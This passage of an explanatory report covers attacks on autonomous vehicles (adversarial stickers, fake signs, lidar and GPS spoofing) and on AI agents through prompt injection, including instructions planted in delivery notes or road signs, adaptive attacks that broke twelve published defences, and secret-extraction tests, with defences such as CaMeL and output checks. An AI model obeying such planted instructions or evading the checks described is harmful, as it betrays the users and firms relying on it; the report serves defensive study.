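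An attack built to fool one detector may well fail on others, though. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested a fake stop-sign pattern from 2019 on eight detectors. It fooled the detector its designers had used to develop it in 98.6% of cases. Its success rate on the other seven ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%.

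### From pixels to stickers

Someone at the kerb cannot edit the pixels inside a van. They can only print something and stick it up, and the camera will then photograph it from changing distances and angles in whatever light there is. A change of 0.03 per pixel would vanish in the printing. Physical attacks therefore need much larger changes than digital ones, as Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, point out. The usual solution is to let the sticker have any colours at all but limit the area it covers, and to optimise it for many viewing conditions at once:

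$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x+d)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $t$ is a random change of distance, angle or lighting, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such changes. Attackers often add a term that discourages colours a printer cannot reproduce.

In the classic demonstration, from 2018, researchers made a sign classifier fail by putting black and white stickers on real road signs. Detectors, which must find the sign in a scene as well as name it, are harder to fool because they process many overlapping regions of the picture.

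Stickers tend to be most effective over a sign's numerals or text, which is also where drivers look. Ji and colleagues instead placed their patches at the edge of the sign, in colours and textures that blend in with it. Their success rates reached 90%, but against research models that only classify signs.

Known attackers outside research have used cruder methods. NIST notes that the American identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Prosecutors later said a man had beaten the same service with wigs.

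### Thirty attacks on four commercial cars

Most of the evidence on attacks against road-sign recognition used to come from research models, and each test on commercial cars had covered only one car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from popular brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. They took the three published sticker attacks that had shown some ability to transfer to other models, and built each on two research models. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, making five pairs of car and sign and, with three attacks and two research models, 30 combinations.

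The researchers drove each car past each doctored sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised the untouched signs every time.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any run. In the other two they worked every time, though each combination was tested only three times. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models. Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and neither fooled that car's speed-limit function.

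The small number of trials may also have hidden some attacks that work. An attack with a 60% success rate would fail three times in a row in about 6% of cases, so one or two of the 28 failures may conceal a moderately good attack. The low speed also helped the cars by giving them more time to recognise each sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph. The failures are less likely to be due to poor copies of the attacks. The designers had not published their code, but the researchers' versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were built on.

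Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because they counted all the sales of five brands but tested only one model each from four of them.

### Memory of detected signs

Part of the gap comes from how long cars store a detected sign, which the older papers had not considered. Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign after a minute. They store a detected sign and its location until they have passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds.

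A car with such a memory needs to recognise a sign only once as it approaches, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed whenever the car could recognise it. Earlier papers averaged the success rate over individual video frames. By that measure, an attack that works at long range but fails up close looks half successful, even though it fails completely against a car with memory.

To estimate the effect, Wang and colleagues divided the approach into segments long enough for the car to memorise a sign, then multiplied the segments' success rates together. The table shows their calculation applied to the three attacks, averaged over six research models that the attackers had not trained on.

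| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Average success per frame | Success allowing for memory | Combinations that worked on the cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 6.67% |

Allowing for memory cuts the average to about a third, the largest single drop in the table. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car fooled by two of them had it. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and some of the cars probably have better models.

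The white-box results reveal more about the attacks themselves. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% when the calculation allowed for memory. The attack always worked beyond 25 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and one stretch where it fails is enough for the system to detect the sign.

### Hiding a sign and faking one

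Suppose that one of the delivery firm's vans sees a sign 20 times as it approaches, and treat the sightings as independent. An attacker's stickers hide the sign in 90% of sightings. To hide it altogether they must work every time, which has a probability of

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

Now suppose instead that the attacker puts up a poster that the van mistakes for a stop sign in only 10% of sightings. A single success is enough, because the van will remember the sign:

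$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The poor fake succeeds 88% of the time and the good disguise 12%. To have a 50% chance overall, the attacker needs a success rate of about 97% per sighting when hiding a sign, but only 3.4% when faking one.

Consecutive frames look alike, so a sticker that fails in one is likely to fail in the next, which means real sightings are not independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the chances would be 90% for hiding and 10% for faking. The real chances lie somewhere between these figures and those for independent sightings. Still, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a hiding and a faking attack from the same 2019 paper. Allowing for memory, hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time on unfamiliar models, and faking 64.2%.

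Ma and colleagues tested fake traffic signs on commercial cars, using an image generator to make pictures that a detector reads as a traffic sign but a person takes for street art or a logo. They found that people rely mainly on a sign's text, whereas detectors rely more on shape and colour. When the researchers left out the word "STOP", only 19% of participants still saw a stop sign, but the pictures fooled the detector 82% of the time.

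The researchers drove two cars from leading brands past fake signs ten times in each arrangement, moving each car away between runs to clear its memory. One car faced a fake 5 km/h limit and the other a fake children-crossing sign, and the fakes succeeded in 97% of runs. In outdoor tests on research models, the average success rate was 83.3%, though fake stop signs worked in only 47.8% of frames at night. In a driving simulator, the fake stop sign caused a needless stop in all ten runs, while older fakes caused none because the simulated car detected them too late.

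Of 121 people, only 21% took the pictures for real signs and only 41% thought such an image was likely to turn up in daily life. Many passers-by would therefore find one odd, though they might not report it.

Requiring several sightings before the van stores a sign in memory would make signs harder to fake but easier to hide. In the example above, requiring three sightings out of 20 cuts the fake's chance of success from 88% to 32% and raises the disguise's from 12% to 68%. A stored map of known signs would help against both attacks, since the van could double-check a stop sign that is not on the map and look more closely for one that is. But the map would be wrong wherever the road authority had just changed the signs.

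### Training on attacks

A developer can also make the model itself harder to fool. Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training formula:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \;\max_{\lVert d_i \rVert \le e} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+d_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Adversarial training is a minimax problem. The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters to perform as well as possible on the altered pictures. In practice, the developer runs a repeated gradient attack on every batch of pictures, then trains the model on the results with the correct labels. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Weaker attacks need less computation but produce a model that is easier to fool.

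NIST describes adversarial training's loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures as an inherent trade-off. One explanation is that models exploit faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label. Suppose 95% of the stop signs in the training data have a certain fine texture, which an ordinary model learns to use. Because the texture is so faint, an attacker can erase or imitate it within the limit $e$, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore it and rely on coarser features that may be less accurate. The van firm would have to accept lower accuracy in everyday driving in return for protection against an attack that may never happen.

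The protection also depends on the kind of change the developer trained against. A model hardened against faint changes to every pixel will not necessarily withstand a bright sticker in one corner. The developer can train on stickers too, but has to guess roughly what they will look like.

Some other defences only hid the gradient. They added a step to the model that made the gradient useless, so the standard attack failed and the model looked robust. Other researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and the attack worked again. Researchers broke several published defences this way before 2025, so a good score against a standard attack alone is poor evidence of robustness.

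### A certificate from random noise

With randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of a picture, the developer can calculate how large a change each input withstands. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. No change shorter than

$$R = s \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

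can alter the smoothed answer. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the model's answer flips across a flat boundary. If the attacker shifts the picture by a distance $r$ straight towards that boundary, the probability of the original answer falls from $p$ to

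$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/s\big).$$

As long as $r$ is below $R$, this stays above one half and the answer remains the most common one. The defender is at least as well off with any other shape of boundary. The developer must estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each by less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels in a normal image file. Turning 100 pixels from black to white is a change of length about 17. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee against stickers, which are the attack a van is most likely to face.

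More noise does not always help. With $s = 1$, the model has to recognise the sign through noise as large as the whole range of brightness. If $p$ then drops to 0.7, the radius is 0.52, smaller than before. Running the model on 100 copies of each frame also takes 100 times as much computing, which is difficult in a vehicle that has to react within a fraction of a second.

### False echoes

Unlike sticker attacks, which leave the sensor working correctly, spoofing attacks falsify what it measures. Neither adversarial training nor a small certified radius was designed for changes as large as those spoofing causes.

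Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of its own laser pulse. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means an object is 15 metres away, because light travels the 30 metres out and back in that time. An attacker with a suitable laser can swamp the real echoes so that an object disappears, or send timed pulses that make a false one appear. For years researchers did this only in laboratories or against vehicles moving at walking pace. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which describes attacks on a lidar on a car moving at up to 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away.

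Their device finds its target with an infrared camera, since a lidar constantly emits infrared light. A motor then keeps the attacking lasers pointed at the lidar. The device consists of off-the-shelf parts that cost about $2,300. Laboratory instruments and a laptop added another $11,400, but the most expensive instrument has substitutes that cost a few hundred dollars.

At 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at this speed, not counting the distance travelled while reacting. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time at distances of 10 to 40 metres, so the attack caused the misses.

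Newer lidars vary the interval between two pulses and accept only echoes with the matching interval. The researchers got round this by firing laser pulses so rapidly that some matched the interval by chance. They fired only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide, so that the laser did not overheat. At 60 km/h this hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres. The evidence is weaker between 20 and 30 metres, where the attack's success rate was 50% but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without any attack. Stronger checks on the pulses would help the defender, but they require more laser power, which may harm people's eyes.

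The researchers also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Travelling at no more than 5 km/h, it drove into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. In another run, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The fake-wall attack requires knowing the lidar's scanning pattern, and it does not work on newer lidars that randomise their timing.

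*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that ordinary flat mirrors can also add objects to a lidar's view or remove them, and that this led to hazardous driving in experiments with Autoware. Randomising the timing of the lidar's pulses does not prevent this, because a mirror reflects those same pulses.

### False positions

Self-driving vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to the previous one or to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes attacks on ground vehicles that shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. Such attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive features, because in streets full of corners and walls the genuine points outweighed the false ones in the matching.

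*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round that. Positioning software pairs nearby points in successive scans and throws out pairs that are too far apart, for example by more than a metre. The attack projects a false wall that moves towards and away from the vehicle just slowly enough to stay under this limit. With ten scans a second and a limit of one metre, the attack worked best at 9.8 metres per second, or 0.98 metres per scan. In simulations on recorded drives, it caused errors of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall.

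The attack also succeeded nearly 100% of the time in an indoor test with real lasers. That figure comes from running the positioning software 100 times on each recording, so it is good evidence that the software fails reliably on those recordings, but much weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed in different places. The test used an older type of lidar, and the researchers expect the attack to work less well against newer ones.

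Jamming drowns out satellite positioning signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Latvia's air navigation service logged 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). From January to October 2026 it logged 848, about 28% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The service thinks the interference is probably connected with Russia's war in Ukraine, and its figures do not separate jamming from spoofing. On the Danish island of Bornholm, a monitoring station recorded 30 cases of jamming and spoofing in 2026 before the year ended, compared with 16 in all of 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026). RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) covers a Georgia Tech study of ships worldwide.

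These figures describe interference over whole regions and do not show that anyone is steering individual vans off course. The delivery firm can expect its vans to lose the signal from time to time, even if nobody is targeting them.

### Checking one sensor against another

Latvia's aviation authority says the interference does not endanger flights, because aircraft do not rely on GPS alone. A van can apply the same principle. Its wheels and motion sensors measure how far it has travelled and how sharply it has turned, and no laser or radio signal from outside changes those readings in the attacks described here. Nagata and colleagues built a defence on this. It compares the speed and direction that the lidar implies with what the motion sensors report, and combines the two differences into one score:

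$$D = w_{\text{ori}}\,E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}\,E_{\text{speed}}.$$

If $D$ passes a threshold, the vehicle ignores its lidar position and relies on motion sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, the defence caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were for real attacks. The researchers had to choose the weights and the threshold in advance, which they concede is difficult for a route they do not know.

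Any such check has to tolerate normal error, and an attacker can stay within that tolerance. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes a detector that sets its threshold at the largest disagreement between GPS and the car's own sensors in its data. If that threshold were 0.3 metres per second, a spoofer could shift the car's position by three metres in ten seconds without triggering an alarm. Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which an error of 0.29 metres was enough to take a vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road.

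*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a spoofer can evade systems that combine sensors by keeping the false positions consistent with the vehicle's real movements and with the road network. The attacker therefore has to know how the vehicle is moving. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) proposes tracking this with a device that has its own motion sensor and is attached to the vehicle. Attaching it requires physical access, which is not hard to get when the vehicle is, for example, a delivery van parked at the kerb.

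Vehicles that check their positions against each other have a similar weakness. If a spoofer shifts every drone in a group by the same distance, their relative positions stay the same and the check misses the attack. In a simulation of eight drones in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), giving some drones an independent fix on the outside world reduced an error of about 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres.

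Cameras and lidar can check each other, but an attacker can exploit their agreement. Pajic, in *Securing Autonomy for Contested World*, summarises a 2022 attack that placed false lidar points in the cone of space where the camera saw a real car. Because the camera confirmed a car in that direction, the combined system accepted the wrong distance. In tests with Baidu's Apollo driving software, the attack made a false car appear to accelerate towards the vehicle.

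How the system combines its sensors matters as much as how many it has. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes how hiding an object such as a pedestrian from the lidar leads to a collision when the lidar dominates the combined result, even if a camera still detects the pedestrian. Pajic's group has worked on weighting each sensor by how reliable it has proved, so that one that keeps contradicting the others loses influence. This works better if the attacker can reach only one sensor at a time, but Sato and colleagues see no great technical obstacle to aiming several lasers at several lidars.

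The van also needs a sensible response when its sensors disagree. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, as a human driver would, and they expect the scrambled points their attack leaves to be easy to detect. The van can navigate by motion sensors for a while, but their errors accumulate, so it has to stop after some distance. The firm would have to choose that distance. If the van stops too readily, anyone with a jammer can easily use it to block a street.

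## Hidden instructions in what an AI agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI reads, and the AI follows them as if they came from its user. A van firm's dispatch agent, for example, could be attacked through the delivery notes it reads.

### How a delivery note becomes a command

Suppose the firm asks its agent to schedule the morning's orders. One order contains a note that reads like a routine notice from the firm and requests a change of address on somebody else's parcel. The program around the model collects the firm's standing instructions, the scheduling task and the text of the orders, and passes them to the model as a single sequence. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, write the model's input at step $t$ as

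$$H_t = (s,\; u,\; a_1, o_1,\; \dots,\; a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Here $s$ stands for the standing instructions and $u$ for the user's task. Each $a$ is an action the agent has taken, and each $o$ is the result, such as the text of an order. The firm writes $s$ and $u$, but anyone with a customer account can write part of an $o$. The model chooses its next action from all of $H_t$. Training makes it more likely to follow $s$ than $o$, but a sentence in $o$ that looks official enough may still override $s$. The program then changes the address, and the agent goes on to schedule the other orders correctly, so nobody at the firm has a reason to check.

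An attacker can use the same hidden instructions against many agents without choosing a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes an email with hidden text that asks for a copy of the user's internal messages. An attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes. Agents that read security logs are also vulnerable, because attackers can influence what the logs contain.

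Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. A model can safely refuse a jailbreaker, but the victim of a prompt injection is an innocent user who still wants the job done. A dispatch agent that discarded every order with an odd note would be secure but nearly useless. He and colleagues therefore measure the attack success rate, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes under attack, and the share it completes without an attack.

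### Commands on signs

In some experimental drones and cars, a model that handles both images and text uses camera pictures to determine the next action. It can handle scenes its developers did not foresee, including a road worker's handwritten sign, but it also reads any other text in view. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for writing signs that exploit this.

Their attacker can put up a sign but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker can, however, send pictures to the same model beforehand, and knows the standing instructions that the vehicle gives it. The attack has two stages. First, a language model proposes short phrases, sees which ones change the target model's answers, and builds up a small list. Then a search program tries combinations of phrase and colours and concentrates on the kinds that work. If $I_i$ is a picture of the scene,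 $p$ the vehicle's own prompt, $g(I_i, \pi)$ the picture with sign $\pi$ added and $y_i$ the answer the attacker wants, the program looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i\big].$$

The sum counts the pictures on which the sign works. The attacker uses many pictures because they cannot know the exact view the camera will have. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each picture of a landing site, the signs worked on 84% of the pictures they were designed for but only 48% of new ones.

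They tested the attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on pictures that were not used to design the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
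| Drone looking for a particular police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car deciding what to do at a pedestrian crossing | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL made the dangerous choice at the crossing in a third of cases without any attack, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was better at the tasks and easier to hijack, which the researchers attribute to its better ability to read text.

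Printed signs also worked on a small robot car that should have stopped for another robot in its path. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it stood to one side, compared with 4.3% with no sign. Its explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In a flight simulator, a drone that had always chosen a clear roof landed on one covered in debris in 92% of runs after the researchers put a sign there.

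The wording mattered more than the appearance. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed a badly worded sign in well-chosen colours 6.3% of the time and a well-worded sign in plain colours 25.5% of the time. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8% on the pictures used to design the signs. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could pick a language that few passers-by read.

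Both models date from 2024 and neither was trained specifically for driving, so the experiments do not show how today's commercial vehicles would respond. A van whose perception model only sorts objects into classes cannot be attacked through written instructions. The problem will grow if manufacturers adopt models that can read text, because the easy remedies remove the abilities that make those models useful. A car that ignores all text cannot follow a road worker's sign, and one that obeys only authenticated people needs a list of them, which is feasible for a household robot but not on a public street.

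### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Most defences for text agents try to get the model, or a second model, to recognise planted instructions. The easiest to add are warnings in the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text so that the model returns to it. Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks, or add a filter that classifies incoming text as safe or suspicious before the model reads it. A fourth group relies on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent still tries to take the same action, the action must have come from the outside text.

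In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They used adaptive attacks, in which a program repeatedly proposed an attack, tried it on the defended model, scored the response and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

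| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
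| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows its design |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks, which their designers wrote in advance, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt warnings and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Little of that protection survives, He and colleagues explain, because all these defences check whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker controls the text. A filter trained to spot commands will pass a note that describes the malicious action as already agreed. A model that has the user's request repeated to it will still carry out an action that the note presents as a necessary first step. To beat MELON, Nasr and colleagues' program added a condition that switched the planted instruction off during the summarising run.

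The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, so they gave their programs plenty of computing power. Against the filters, the attacking program also saw the filter's confidence score, which a customer typing a delivery note would not see. The figures therefore overestimate what an ordinary attacker would achieve. But the human attackers, who had only limited feedback, collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attempts.

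In June 2026, He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. They took the most successful attack of each type against each defence, and the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases while the adaptive ones, which are resource-intensive, ran on a subset of 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

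Their own defence, RETA, trains the model to reason before each step about whether its next action follows from the user's request, which stays the same however the attacker rewords the note. They also rewarded the program that generated the training attacks for variety, so that the model would not learn to resist only one trick. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with an average of 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on the other. These results are promising, but RETA's designers chose the attacks used to test it, as did the designers of most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

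An attack can work without a visibly malicious instruction. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents on pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in requests, security checks or offers. The button led somewhere harmful, but the screen did not show its destination. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to improve the pop-up. Averaged over 21 defence configurations, the agents completed the attacker's goal, such as typing into a fake login page, about 92% of the time.

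### A check in ordinary code

A filter can also be a few lines of ordinary code that check the model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the alternatives. The researchers put three secrets, including a database access code, into the standing instructions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters turned off. A second copy of Gemini then tried to extract them, writing ten attacks per round and learning from the replies. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

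They counted a defence as broken once a single reply scored 0.9 out of 1, which in practice meant that it gave away all three secrets:

| Defence | Round in which it broke | Attacks by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening of incoming text | 39 | 390 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking the firm's instructions above the user's | 247 | 2,470 |
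| Rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
| Output check in code | Held for 500 rounds | 5,000 |
| All of these combined | Held for 500 rounds | 5,000 |

After 25 rounds, only 0.4% of attacks on the last defence to break had extracted anything. It then failed suddenly, which a short test would have missed. Configurations with the output check had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks across repeated runs.

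That zero is less impressive than it sounds, because a reply that passed the check could hardly score as a leak. The check blocked replies that contained pieces of the standing instructions, and the scoring program searched for much the same strings. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells this kind of testing, concede that a secret could pass both if it was encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The combined defences also did well without the output check. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 got something out, but the worst scored 0.1, and leaking a single secret would have scored 0.3.

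The result does support the narrower conclusion that a check in code is reliable wherever the firm can state exactly what must never happen, because hidden instructions cannot change how a string comparison works. For example, the firm could block any message to a customer that contains an address from somebody else's order, but it could not list every bad delivery route.

### The newest models and the persistent attacker

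Developers report steady improvement. Anthropic says Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of injections hidden in outside material, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 0.41% of adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded against Anthropic's earlier Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against its Opus 4.8.

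How well an agent resists hidden instructions depends heavily on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

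As with a fake stop sign that a van sights many times, one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, even though the agent resists 99% of attempts. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success at $p = 0.01$ and 693 at $p = 0.001$, so making a model ten times as resistant means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. Anthropic regards a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk and says that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

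Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give an 86% chance of at least one success in ten tries, which is higher than the rate measured against Opus 4.6 after 200. Attacks probably never worked in some situations and worked almost immediately in others. But an attacker who learns from failures does better over time, as in the tests by Deep and colleagues. The firm can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how many orders a new account may place and having staff review accounts whose notes repeatedly trigger a filter. These measures do not help against text on a public web page, where the attacker gets a new attempt each time another agent reads it.

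### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Since some injections will succeed, as the NIST taxonomy warns, the firm can separate instructions from data. A planning model sees only the firm's instructions and the user's task, and it writes the steps before the system opens a customer's note. A second model reads the note and supplies a value the plan needs, but it cannot act. An ordinary program then carries out the plan. A malicious note can make that value wrong but cannot add a step.

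CaMeL, a system of this kind, runs the plan in a restricted version of the Python programming language with rules about what each step may do. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared it with other defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and a fixed attack:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
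| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Detector that flags suspicious text | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Second model that removes private data from the agent's actions | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Second model that cleans incoming text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

The figures here for CaMeL are its designers' own, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. CaMeL stopped every attack, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks was about 29 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Such losses are largest when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, if the agent reads that the shop is closed on Tuesdays and the parcel should go next door unless it needs a signature, a plan written in advance may have no step for that.

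The cleaning model seems to offer the better trade-off, since it lowers task completion by only nine percentage points. But it is itself a language model that reads hostile text, so an attacker can try to fool it, and its zero attack success rate was measured against one fixed attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue in the same paper that the attacks in such benchmarks are too weak. CaMeL's protection comes from the structure of the program, so better wording alone should not defeat it. The detector was the worst choice because it halved the number of tasks completed without an attack.

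Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data that its current task requires. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that application code should check every action against what the authenticated user is allowed to do. The dispatch agent could then read and change only the order it is handling. If a note contained an instruction to fetch other people's addresses, the agent could not get them, even if the model tried to comply. However, the agent also could not notice that two neighbours' parcels should travel together. The firm can recover most of this lost efficiency by leaving routes to a conventional planning program that receives addresses and parcel sizes but no notes.

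TechRepublic also recommends human approval for payments, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. But if the vans make 80,000 deliveries a day and 2% involve a late change of address, a person who spends one minute approving each change needs almost 27 hours, or more than three working days. Somebody who approves hundreds of nearly identical requests will probably also stop reading them carefully. The firm would do better to reserve approval for rare and costly actions, such as redirecting a valuable parcel to an address the customer has never used, and let the agent handle the rest.

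None of this transfers easily to a vehicle that reads signs, because it has no time to ask a person. It can still have a separate braking system that takes input from distance sensors and cannot be overridden by the language model. In the robot-car experiment, such a system would have stopped the car before it reached the obstacle, regardless of the sign. But it would not stop a van from following a false sign into an empty street.

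## Ordinary software flaws, compromised suppliers and stolen models

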